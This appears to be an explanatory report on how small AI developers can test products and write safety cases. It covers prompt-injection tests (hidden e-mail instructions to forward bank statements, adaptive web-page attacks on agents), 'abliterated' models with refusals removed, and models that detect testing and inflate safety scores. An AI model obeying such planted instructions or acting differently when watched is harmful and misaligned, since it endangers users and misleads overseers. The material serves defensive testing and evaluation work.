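Engineers building an agent that reads e-mail can test it for **prompt injection** by writing 50 messages with hidden instructions, such as an order to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. They replace the real "send" function with a fake one that only records what the agent tries to send. Any message addressed to the stranger is a failure. The engineers should vary where the instruction appears, since the agent may ignore it in an e-mail but obey it in an attached file.

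**Data leakage.** The dental engineers can create an imaginary patient with a made-up allergy, then use a second patient's account to try to extract it. A program searches every reply for the allergy's made-up name. The model might translate or paraphrase the name, which the search would miss, so a person should also read a sample of the replies.

**Refusals.** A team that has fine-tuned a model can send the same harmful and harmless requests to the old and new versions, in every language its customers use. The harmless ones show whether the new version has started to refuse too much.

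Testing for the product's own hazards usually requires someone who knows the field, and that person's time is scarce. A pharmacist who writes one test request a minute needs more than 33 hours to write 2,000. The pharmacist can save time by writing 200 varied requests and having a program produce misspelled, translated and reworded versions. These variants add fewer new ideas than the same number of original requests would, so the engineers should report the number of originals and the number of variants separately.

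A **regression** is something that used to work and no longer does. Once the team has written its tests, it can run them automatically after every change to the model, the instructions or the software. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the engineers should repeat each important case several times. They should also add a new case whenever a customer reports a failure. Regression testing is probably the best use of a tiny developer's time, because a test written in a day can catch mistakes for years.

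These methods mostly suit products built on language models. A team that trains a model to spot skin cancer needs photographs with confirmed diagnoses rather than Petri or garak. The photographs must include enough melanomas on dark skin to measure how many the model misses, and the team may need a hospital's help to get them.

### What it should leave to others

#### Human uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compare their success. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Recruiting and supervising 400 people, possibly in a laboratory, would take more than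 a tiny developer's entire staff.

#### Expert biology red-teaming

Only specialists can tell whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, and few of them are available for hire. Their tests may also produce answers that are dangerous to store or send. A small company can run WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, on its model in an afternoon. Each question has four options, so a score close to 25% is useful evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. A high score can't show whether the model could guide someone through real laboratory work, so a team that gets one should seek outside help or choose another model.

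#### Strong elicitation

Getting a model to perform at its best takes money and expertise. Wang and colleagues ran four agent programs with the same model, GPT-4.1. Each had a similar success rate, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best alone. The study used more than $40,000 in model fees and 1,000 hours on high-end AI chips, without training any model specifically for the tasks.

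A tiny developer can copy the cheaper parts of this work by switching on the model's longest reasoning, allowing several attempts and trying two agent programs. That should prevent the worst underestimates of what the model can do. But an attacker may spend months on the same model, so the developer's claim needs either a wide safety margin or safeguards that don't depend on the model being weak.

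### Is there a minimal set of tests?

Nobody has yet produced a short list of safety tests that suits every small developer. The Agency Fund and C4GD convened a meeting on generative AI in the social sector, where one group tried to define "minimal viable safety evaluations" for charities and similar organisations. According to an account published by Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on misinformation and online abuse, the group ended up with three design practices instead of a list of tests.

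A small team can limit the length of conversations, because a model's protections tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. It can also have a second model check each answer against the user's question, which helps keep the product to its purpose, and it can record the system's inputs and outputs. This approach has been compared to cybersecurity, where a few good habits remove perhaps 80% of the risk.

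The advice is sensible and inexpensive to follow, and it came from people who had seen failures such as bots that revealed information about caste or answered questions about the sex of an unborn child. But a charity could adopt all three practices and still not know how often its bot reveals someone's caste. Its engineers can test each practice by checking that the software ends the conversation at the limit, measuring how many bad answers the second model misses, and confirming that they can find a known conversation in the logs.

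Under the proportionality method, a small team would run one suitable test for each serious hazard, starting with the cheapest, and a harder test wherever the first result leaves real doubt. This seems a better minimum than a universal list of tests, which would probably be either too long for most products or too vague to be useful.

### Three budgets

Tool makers rarely publish how much staff time their tests take. The figures below are rough estimates, in person-days, for engineers who know their product and have a working knowledge of Python. They apply to a product like the dental assistant, built on a rented model.

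| Work | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards and choose tests | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Write and run tests for the product's own hazards, permissions and data leaks | 1.5 | 5 | 14 |
| Test refusals and prompt injection, starting from ready-made tests | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Explore behaviour with Petri or Bloom | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Read transcripts and check the scoring by hand | 1 | 4 | 12 |
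| Fix problems, retest and automate | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Run a trial with a few customers and read the messages | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total person-days** | **5** | **20** | **60** |
| **Model fees** | **Under $100** | **About $1,000** | **About $5,000** |

At $600 a day per engineer, the staff time would cost $3,000 for five days, $12,000 for 20 days or $36,000 for 60 days, so using cheaper models would save little. A team of four has about 240 working days in three months, of which the 60-day budget would take 25% and the 20-day budget about 8%.

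One week of testing is enough for a narrow product that can do little damage, such as an assistant that drafts messages for a receptionist to approve. The engineers can check every permission, write about 200 test requests and find the obvious failures. They won't have time to test long conversations or unusual attacks, so the safety case should not claim much about either.

A month of testing suits most products that send messages to the public without approval. It allows three days for exploring behaviour with Petri or Bloom, and four for reading transcripts and checking scores. Anthropic advertised Petri as needing "only minutes of hands-on effort" to test an idea. That may be true of starting a run, but a person still has to decide whether a worrying transcript shows a real problem, or the team won't know what the scores mean.

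A quarter of testing makes sense for an agent that can spend money or change important records, or for a chatbot whose users may be in distress. By the end of it, the team should have evidence from real use, since customers will write things that neither the pharmacist nor the auditor model tried. If a tiny developer can't test for that long, it can reduce the agent's permissions until a month of testing is enough.

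## How much does a clean test result prove?

If a system passes 300 independent tests, its failure rate on similar inputs is probably below about 1%. With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. The result proves less if the tests resemble one another. It may prove almost nothing about real use if the tests leave out what users actually do, the model detects that it is being tested, or the grader misses failures. A small team can find and fix many of these problems in a few days, but no amount of testing can prove that the system will never fail.

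### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

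(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, even zero.

The table shows how quickly the work grows. The third column assumes a specialist writes one test a minute, as the pharmacist did for the dental assistant.

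| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent trials needed | Time to write them | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours | 63% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 hours | 10% |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 5,000 hours | 1% |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a flawed model would pass AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of requests would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time. A model that fails on 0.1% would get one 59% of the time, and a model that fails on 0.01% would get one 95% of the time. A clean result on a test of this size is therefore good evidence that a model has no common failures, but very poor evidence that it has no rare ones.

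The developer also has to count the right trials. The pharmacist sent the dental assistant 2,000 requests for a drug dose, but a request tests the filter only if the reply names a drug. If the model refused 1,800 requests and named a drug in the other 200 replies, the filter was tested 200 times, and the bound on its miss rate is 1.5% instead of 0.15%. The engineers can easily get more trials by running the filter on thousands of replies that name drugs, without using the model.

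Even large developers often leave out the exact number of failures and trials. Among nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures, because some results are given without a denominator or rounding rule.

### When tests resemble one another

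Most test sets contain groups of similar items, such as misspelled versions of one request, and results within a group tend to match. The usual correction is to divide the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between their results. This gives roughly the number of independent tests that would provide the same evidence.

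Suppose a program turns 100 templates into 3,000 prompts, 30 from each, and the correlation r between results from the same template is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 309 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate returns to about 1%.

Kaur warns that applying the rule of three to this reduced number is only a rough method. A fuller calculation, the beta-binomial model, gives each template its own failure rate. In this example, it gives a bound of about 0.45%, still more than four times the 0.1% calculated from the raw count.

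The team also can't measure r from a clean result, because every test had the same outcome. It can estimate r from an earlier round in which some tests failed. Otherwise it can make the most cautious assumption and count each template as one test, which gives a bound of 3%. The best remedy is to write more templates. If the 3,000 prompts came from 300 templates, with r still at 0.3, they would count as about 811 independent prompts and the rough bound would fall to 0.37%.

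When some tests do fail, free software can measure how related questions affect the uncertainty of the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for them tripled the standard error, a measure of that uncertainty, on one reading test and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this calculation.

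Because a model's answers vary, repeating a prompt can reveal failures that a few tries would miss. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three tries in a row 86% of the time. Broadwater (2026) repeated each prompt 100 times in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. About 5.5% of the replies failed even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, and 7.6% failed at a temperature of 1. A team should therefore test at the temperature its product uses and should not count ten replies to one prompt as ten independent trials.

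### What persistence does to a low failure rate

A clean result on 3,000 independent tests can't rule out a failure rate just below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts to cause a failure has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers also learn from their failures, which this formula doesn't account for. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes an experiment in which web pages contained hidden instructions for seven AI agents. The original attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise each attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

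The success rate on the first attempt did not predict those results. If the 64 attempts were independent, attacks on one agent would have succeeded on 27% of tasks, but they succeeded on 65%. For another agent, the same calculation gives 73%, but the attacks succeeded on 31%. Some agents apparently resist most attacks on a given task however many times the attacker tries, while others fail once the attacker rewords the attack.

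A developer can reduce this risk by limiting attempts. If the dental assistant passes a conversation to a receptionist after ten blocked replies, a patient with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 1% chance of success. The limit works well where each account belongs to a known patient, but much less well where anyone can open a new account in seconds.

Testing with skilled attackers also helps, mainly by finding weaknesses. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. If five such campaigns fail, the 95% upper bound on the next campaign's chance of success is still 45%.

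### Tests that measure something else

The arithmetic applies only to inputs like those in the tests, scored the same way. A test with "safety" in its name may have little to do with the hazard in a particular safety case.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared the rankings. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models differently. For refusal and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. On BBQ, a popular test of bias, the models' accuracy correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Many BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is "not answerable", so a model can fail through poor reasoning without being biased. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations don't prove the tests are bad, because safety has many aspects.

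Safety tests disagree more about some harms than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five safety tests on 13 open-weight models. The tests ranked the models similarly for fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not for privacy (0.29). Models fine-tuned for a specialised field had the least stable rankings, and one finance model's position varied by nine places. Many tiny developers make this kind of model, so they should be especially wary of relying on one public score.

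An agent can also pass a safety test because it is too clumsy to do the harmful task, and a more capable model would remove that protection. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) investigates this problem in agents that operate phones. Tests for agents also give inconsistent results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), three tests ranked the same 18 models, with a median correlation between tests of only 0.22.

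The easiest remedy is to drop every test whose failure would not be an example of the harm named in the safety case, which takes an afternoon. For an agent, the engineers should also run a harmless version of each task. If the agent can't forward an e-mail when its user asks, its failure to forward one to a thief is no evidence of safety. These checks make the tests relevant but don't ensure that they cover enough situations. A team whose users hold long conversations needs long test conversations, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety tests it surveyed used only a single exchange.

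### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen a test during training may remember the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, an open model from Baidu, solved one problem from the programming test HumanEval and then wrote out the next problems, including the official solutions and a spelling mistake. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the test. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items on 20 tests, the model's average score fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among four models.

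Models can also overfit to a test without memorising it. In the same paper, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of a set of programming tasks but only 68% after small changes to the requirements or starting code.

These tests measure ability, so leakage makes a model look stronger than it is. That error is on the cautious side when a developer is arguing that its model lacks an ability. Leakage is more dangerous when the correct answer is a refusal, because a model may have learned to refuse the published wording of a harmful request but still answer a reworded version.

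A team can avoid this by writing new test items and keeping them private. The pharmacist's unpublished requests can't have been in the model's training data, and they will remain useful if nobody posts them online and the supplier doesn't train on its customers' messages. A team can also compare the model's scores on public and private items of similar difficulty. With 200 of each, a drop from 90% on the public items to 80% on the private ones would be strong evidence of a problem, but with 50 it could easily be chance.

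New test items eliminate direct leakage, but not every form of prior exposure. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. The model may have read those reports, in which case it can recall an answer without doing the reasoning the test is supposed to measure.

### Tests that everything passes

A test is saturated when nearly every system gets the same top score. Desai and colleagues set aside four of their 56 tests because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that a saturated test can still be informative about weaker models. A team training a small model therefore shouldn't reject a test just because the leading models pass it.

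Engineers can check whether a pass means anything by running the tests on a positive control, a deliberately flawed system that the tests should catch. Kaur observes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Without that rate, a reader can't judge how surprising it would be for a flawed model to pass.

A team can check its refusal tests by running them on an "abliterated" model, an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses. Anyone can download one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three among the 13 models they tested. Excluding one grader that flagged almost everything, two of the three ranked among the four least safe models under every combination of prompts and graders the researchers tried. If such a model scores well on a team's tests, the tests need fixing.

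The dental engineers can build their own controls by making 20 copies of the filter, each with a different flaw. One copy might not recognise brand names, and another might ignore text in capital letters. Software engineers call this mutation testing. Suppose the pharmacist's tests catch 17 of the 20, so a flawed filter passes about 15% of the time, and a sound filter passes 95% of the time. A clean result is then about six times as likely from a sound filter as from a flawed one. A reader who first thought the filter was equally likely to be sound or flawed should now be about 86% confident that it is sound.

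This positive control takes about a day, and it measures the strength of the evidence instead of leaving the developer to guess it. The engineers can also use the three copies that passed to work out which tests to add. But the control covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. According to research summarised in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), these models tend to refuse more often and get inflated safety scores. In other experiments, changing models' internal representation of being tested altered how readily they complied with harmful requests.

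Small developers can't assume that only the most advanced models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports test recognition among 37 open models from seven families. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau followed the Olmo family through training and found that the ability was already present in the base model and grew stronger during fine-tuning.

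More realistic tests are the best remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) based its tests on past conversations with real users instead of invented ones. The models took these conversations for tests about as often as they took real use for a test, which was not true of traditional tests. The method also gave useful forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release. It still worked when the conversations came from public collections, so a team with no users of its own can try it.

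The dental engineers could use old messages from the clinics, with permission and with the patients' details removed. This should correct most of the bias for ordinary conversations. It would help less with attacks, which are rare in such messages. A claim that depends only on the system's permissions avoids the problem altogether.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, and programs that break a task into steps. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The review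 is three years old, so its figures are only a rough guide to today's models.

Published scores may understate what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight large developers had disclosed about how they elicited their 2025 models' full capabilities in testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several methods, but the comparison lists none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Three of those five companies' models were open-weight, and a small team might well adapt one. A low score for such a model could mean that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit its capabilities.

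Besides allowing long reasoning and several attempts, a team can test a larger model from the same family, which costs little to rent. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about nine times as much compute as training one with 8 billion on the same amount of text. If the larger model also clearly fails, the smaller one would probably still fail after an improvement equivalent to five times its training compute. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model would still fail after a twentyfold gain, several improvements combined, or fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself.

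### Graders that miss failures

When a test produces thousands of replies, most teams use another model to grade them. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, checked a GPT-5-based grader against human labels. People had labelled 1,250 replies for each of four kinds of harm, making 5,000 labels. The grader matched about 93% of these labels, but only because most replies were harmless. It missed 76 of the 146 labels that marked harm and raised 233 false alarms. Most of the harmful replies were mild, so a grader may do better on flagrant cases.

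A grader's definition of harm can also differ from the developer's. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight graders to the same 1,040 replies, 48 of which a researcher had judged harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed three of these, the HarmBench classifier missed 21, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. Many of the moderation tool's misses involved false news or reviews, for which it has no category. Two of the graders gave opposite results for which of two models was easier to attack, while the human labels showed little difference. Those labels came from one person, so they are an imperfect standard too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader caught 69% of the breaches that a human found in a sample chosen to include many difficult cases.

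If a grader catches only a fraction s of the failures, the rule of three's bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). For example, a clean result on 3,000 independent tests gives a bound of 0.2% if the grader catches half of the failures.

The usual remedy is for a person to read a random sample of the replies that passed. This is good for finding unexpected kinds of failure but an inefficient way to measure a grader. If someone reads 300 passes and finds no mistakes, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of passes are hidden failures.

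The team can check the grader more efficiently by giving it replies known to be bad. A pharmacist can write 60 in an hour. If the grader catches all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate from the 3,000 tests rises only from 0.1% to about 0.105%. Because this combines two 95% bounds, confidence in the result could be as low as 90%. Invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the team should include real failures from earlier tests. If a program can detect the harm exactly, for example because a fake "send" function records every e-mail, the team doesn't need a model grader.

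### What a limited release adds

The best evidence about real use comes from a small trial with someone ready to catch mistakes. Suppose the two clinics in the dental trial each send 30 messages a day for 65 working days. If staff find no drug names in those 3,900 messages, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.08%. Unlike an invented test, the trial covers the whole product and real patients. But 12 clinics would send about 94,000 messages a year, so the trial alone can't rule out 72 failures a year.

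The logs become more useful if the engineers also count what the filter stopped. If it held back 20 of the 3,900 messages, the model names a drug in about 1 message in 200. Suppose the engineers have also tested the filter on 3,000 independent replies that name drugs, and it missed none. Its miss rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives at most about 1 failure in 200,000 messages, or roughly one every two years across the 12 clinics. This is a much stronger claim than either the trial or the filter test could support alone. The calculation is valid only if the replies in the filter test resemble those the assistant writes in use.

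After release, engineers can treat a rise in blocked messages as an early sign that a dangerous one may get through. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) recommends such monitoring, along with small beta tests, because a forecast made before release may not hold when users start to behave differently.

### What testing before release cannot establish

Testing can't prove that a harm is impossible. Only an argument about the design, such as one based on permissions, can do that.

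Testing alone also cannot show that a very rare catastrophe is rare enough. Kaur calculates that a clean result from 100,000 independent trials is only weak evidence about any harm that occurs less than about once in 70,000 trials. For a harm that rare, the result would shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two. A developer worried about such a harm has to limit what the system can do or find other evidence.

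A clean result also puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless there is reason to think real inputs resemble the tests, because all the failures could come from a kind of message nobody tried. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users, the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages. But those messages were mostly ordinary, and the prompts may be closer to what attackers write. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

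Finally, no test can include attacks and tools that people invent after the release. An honest account of the dental filter's tests would therefore be modest: "The filter missed nothing in 3,000 tests made from 100 templates. Its miss rate on similar messages is probably below 1%, and the tests caught 17 of 20 deliberately broken versions."

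## What has to be written down, and how is it kept true?

An outsider can check a small safety case using seven records. For a product like the dental assistant, these come to eight to ten pages plus the stored test results. Small organisations already keep similar records when they sell software to England's National Health Service (NHS), run a café or fly drones commercially. Their experience suggests that producing the documents is fairly easy, but keeping them accurate as the product changes and making sure somebody still understands them is harder.

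### The seven records

The lengths below are rough estimates for a narrow product.

| Record | Contents | Likely length | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and setting | Exact versions of the model, instructions and filter; every tool and permission; the users, languages and sites covered | 1 page | A model card or the EU's Model Documentation Form |
| Hazard log | One row per hazard, with its cause, possible harm, safeguards, remaining risk, owner, status and dates | 2–3 pages | An NHS hazard log |
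| Argument | The claims, the reasoning from the evidence to each claim, and every known defeater with its answer | 2 pages | A published safety case template |
| Test records | Prompts, settings, raw replies, scores and the commands that produced them | Half a page per test, plus files | Logs from a tool such as Inspect |
| Release decision | What the team is releasing, which risks remain, who accepted them and who disagreed | Half a page | An approval in the team's code-sharing system |
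| Expiry conditions | An end date and a list of changes that suspend the case | Half a page | A checklist |
| Incident and withdrawal plan | How users report problems, who responds, how to switch the product off and what replaces it | 1 page | The team's plan for outages |

The Model Documentation Form is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It includes a model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, so it suits a team that trains its own model. A team that rents a model could not fill in most of the form, but can ask the provider for the answers intended for customers. The form has no section for a product's hazards or for an argument, so it can replace only the first record. A team with a high-risk product should organise all seven records around the AI Act's technical documentation, which requires much of the same information, to avoid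 writing it twice.

The developer should preserve the hazard log's history. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, states that a log must show each hazard's life cycle from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. A reader can then see whether the team found a hazard before release or only after a complaint.

A good test record lets an outsider rerun the test with one command and get a similar score. Nobody can rerun the test once a supplier retires a rented model, so the team must also keep the model's raw replies, with any patients' details removed. If the prompts are secret, the team can publish a hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A reviewer who later sees the prompts can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

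The person who signs the release decision should preferably not be the one who wrote the argument, even in a team of four. The engineers should try the off switch before release and time the shutdown. If twelve clinics each send 30 messages in an eight-hour day, a shutdown that takes four hours lets another 180 messages through.

### How the NHS does it

The DCB0129 standard requires companies of every size that make health software for the NHS to write safety cases. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standard dates from 2009. The maker must manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety and whom a small firm can hire part-time. The main documents are a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, which summarises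 the argument and evidence.

A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the hospital or other organisation that uses the software. The maker can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each customer must assess the product in its own setting. A tiny AI developer and its customers could divide the work the same way.

Concentric's *Clinical safety case report* (2025) shows that such a document can be as short as roughly 1,500 words. Concentric makes a web application through which patients consent to treatment. The report lists 15 hazards, such as attaching a consent form to the wrong patient's record, and rates six as moderate and nine as low. Depending on the installation, ten to twelve of these hazards need safeguards that the hospital must provide, and a separate hazard log marks which ones. The company has retired two further hazards and does not reuse their numbers, so nobody can confuse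 an old entry with a new one.

The report names the safety officer, who approves every release, assesses every bug report for clinical risk and reviews the documents at least once a year. A team of five could copy all of this. The report's main claim, that all foreseeable hazards "are known", is its weakest part because no outsider could verify it. The report also leaves the reasons for each rating to the hazard log. A tiny AI developer should put a narrower claim and its main evidence in the report, where a customer will see them.

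#### What went wrong

Most NHS organisations can't produce these documents for the software they use. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Those that gave figures reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where data on safety cases existed, 17.3% of deployments had both the maker's case and the user's, 13.3% had only one, and 70.1% had neither. (The percentages come from slightly different groups of respondents, so they add up to more than 100.)

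These figures describe what buyers have on file, so some makers may have written good cases that nobody requested. One organisation said it did not ask for the maker's case when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had. Oskrochi and a colleague on the study also sell clinical safety services, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products, which suggests that the standards are workable.

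A follow-up study, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), found that organisations had an average of about one full-time safety officer each. In the original survey, organisations used an average of 83 products. An officer working 220 days a year would have less than three days a year for each product, and most officers did the work on top of another job. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective checking.

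A safety case on file can still be a poor one. Oskrochi did not grade the cases but describes three known faults: barely adapted templates, cases that nobody updated after the system changed, and complete cases copied from another organisation. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, and the standards include no way to audit a case's quality.

According to NHS England, the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" the current standards, although Oskrochi calls compliance a legal requirement. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and their suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups on revising the standards, and all of them wanted the standards to remain mandatory. Participants widely supported stricter rules for riskier products, and they found gaps in how the standards deal with AI and with software that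 changes every few days.

A tiny developer should therefore expect some customers to file its safety case without reading it. It can make them more likely to read it by putting the customer's duties on the first page, such as having a receptionist check the list of blocked messages every morning.

### Ready-made cases for standard operations

UK law requires food businesses to have written procedures based on a hazard analysis. The Food Standards Agency's *Safer Food Better Business for Caterers* supplies most of that analysis in plain language, so a café owner doesn't have to work out from first principles how food makes people ill. The agency removed jargon from the working pages, including the word "hazard".

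Each topic, such as cleaning cloths or staff illness, has a sheet called a "safe method". One column lists what to do, another explains why, and a third has tick boxes or space for the owner to describe what happens in their own kitchen. The sheet also covers what to do if something goes wrong and how to stop it happening again. The person in charge signs a diary every day but writes notes only about problems and changes. Every four weeks, that person checks the diary for recurring problems.

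The pack suits small caterers because most kitchens share the same main hazards, and experts can analyse those once for everyone. The owner still has to think about how each method applies. Council inspectors then visit and rate the business's hygiene from 0 to 5. Pettifer (2025), in *Good food hygiene is good business*, reports that 82% of customers would avoid a restaurant or takeaway rated two or below. But Pettifer, then interim head of the agency, says that many small businesses miss its latest guidance. A free pack reaches only those who look for it, and an old copy may be out of date.

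For some common types of flight, British drone operators can use a pre-defined risk assessment, which the regulator has already carried out. One of these assessments, PDRA01, covers drones weighing between 250 grams and 25 kilograms that stay within the pilot's sight, including in residential areas. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates in *Apply for a PDRA01 Operational Authorisation* that the application takes 15 minutes. The permission costs £524 and lasts a year, and the authority aims to issue it within 24 hours.

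Operators that write their own risk assessment pay far more, because the authority has to examine it. The Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA Scheme of Charges* (2026) sets the fee for a first application at £2,422 to £17,300, depending on the level of risk. The fee covers 7 to 50 hours of assessment, and each further hour costs £346.

The simpler route is safe only if operators stay within its limits. The Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 to Article 11 Rules for Conducting an Operational Risk Assessment* explains that the conditions attached to a permission help reduce the risk. An operator that breaks those conditions by flying its drone out of sight therefore has no valid risk assessment, however good its paperwork.

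Applicants to the Civil Aviation Authority for a PDRA01 permission no longer send in their operations manual. They only confirm that they have one, and the authority relies on spot checks. Its *Oversight and enforcement process for PDRA01* gives an operator 28 days to supply the manual and maintenance log, along with the flight logs, site surveys and pilots' qualifications for its last three flights. The authority suspends the operator's permission if it fails to supply them, and does so immediately if there is a serious safety problem.

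A regulator or trade body could write a similar pack for a common AI product, such as an assistant that only drafts replies for a person to approve. Whoever writes it would have to set firm limits on the assistant's permissions, require simple records of use, and check a sample of developers. A pack for general-purpose agents would be much harder to write, because their tools and permissions differ so much that there is no standard operation to analyse.

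### When documents replace thought

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is the classic example of one written without thought. Haddon-Cave's official 2009 report traced its failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. As a result, the people responsible for the safety case treated it as a task to complete and did not expect to learn from it.

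That attitude affected every stage, with each organisation relying on somebody else to have done the thinking. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented its work as finished without telling its customer how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. The Ministry of Defence team that owned the case then classed the fire risk that later destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable".

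A small AI team can wrongly assume that its product is safe because the underlying model comes from a reputable company. A simple check is to ask what the team changed because of the safety case. If the team found no new hazard, added no test and removed no permission as a result of writing it, they have probably just described the product they already had.

#### Safety cases that nobody understands

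Language models have made empty paperwork much easier to produce. An engineer can give a model the product's code and a template and get ten fluent pages back within minutes. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence of understanding, because somebody had to understand the system to write it. A case drafted by AI may read just as well even if nobody on the team could defend it.

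Their remedy is a "personal understanding statement" written by the person who makes the decision. It is a small safety case about that person's knowledge. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The decision-maker must understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, what the decision is for and who will bear the consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The last is needed because someone could understand the first three and still answer the wrong question. For example, the dental engineers might debate whether to let the assistant send messages by itself, when having a receptionist approve each one would serve the clinics just as well.

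For each of these subjects, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. The table applies them to the dental assistant's safety argument.

| Ability | What the person who signs the release should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe to a receptionist, without notes, what stops a dangerous dose from reaching a patient |
| Reason | Show how the filter's test results lead to the claimed failure rate |
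| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if a clinic started sending reminders that bypass the filter |
| Challenge | Suggest a plausible defeater that the document omits, such as a patient who sends a photograph of a prescription |
| Revise | Say what the team would have to change if the filter missed ten times as many drug names as expected |

Nobody has to understand everything, but the statement lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. The dental team's decision-maker may not know how a language model works internally, which matters little if the claim depends on the filter. It matters much more if they can't follow why 3,000 similar tests may provide no more evidence than about 300 independent ones. In that case, they can learn the reason, rely on a colleague and record why that colleague deserves trust, or refuse to approve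 the release.

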